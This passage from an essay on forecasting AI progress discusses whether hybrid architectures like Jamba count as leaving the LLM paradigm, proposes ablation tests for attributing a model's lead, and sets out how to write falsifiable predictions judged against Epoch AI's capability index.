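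### Hybrids and the missing date

A new paradigm might arrive gradually, as developers replace parts of LLMs one at a time. Jamba, a language model from AI21 Labs, already combines a few attention layers, which transformers use to relate each piece of text to the others, with many Mamba layers, which need less computation.

Another Manifold market, on whether the first AGI will be a transformer, handles such cases by counting a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between different parts of the input. Jamba is probably not a transformer by this rule, since it has about seven Mamba layers for every attention layer. However, "linear attention", a simplified form, also counts, and researchers have shown that Mamba-like layers are closely related to it mathematically. A trader could therefore argue for either answer, even though this is one of the more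 careful rules available.

A majority rule for training could count a system as a new paradigm even when it follows the old trend. Suppose a system leaves the LLM paradigm when more than half of its training compute goes to something other than predicting human text. By that rule, some of today's LLMs may have changed paradigm in the past year, because the later training stages have grown so much, yet Astra was in line with the old trend.

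For a hybrid, it is more useful to ask what each part contributes. The developers could remove the new component, retrain the model and see how much of its lead disappears. If most of the lead disappears, and the component doesn't depend on human text or a large pretrained network, then the lead comes mainly from the new paradigm, whatever the company calls the product. Gundlach and colleagues used this kind of test on small transformers. Only the developer can run it on a leading model, and it is expensive, so regulators might have to require it.

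Failing that, a forecaster can skip the question of what the system is and ask whether the old lines still predict it.

### Writing a commitment that will hold

Each of the four public commitments lacks something that would have made it more useful. The two bets don't distinguish LLMs from other systems in a way that bears on premise 1, Brooks had no independent judge, and the commenter didn't define full automation. In a better commitment, the writer would name the kind of system, measure, harness, date and judge, and say how much the result would change their mind.

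Someone who accepts premise 1 could predict in writing that by the end of 2030 the top system on the ECI will be one that its developers did not pretrain on human text. Epoch AI would judge the prediction, and if it failed, the person would raise p from 0.05 to at least 0.2. Someone who rejects premise 1 could commit in writing to lowering p from 0.8 to 0.5 or less if the ECI record stays below the interval for a year while training compute quadruples. The two would have to agree beforehand on what happens if Epoch AI can't find out how the top system was trained. The simplest answer is to void the first commitment.
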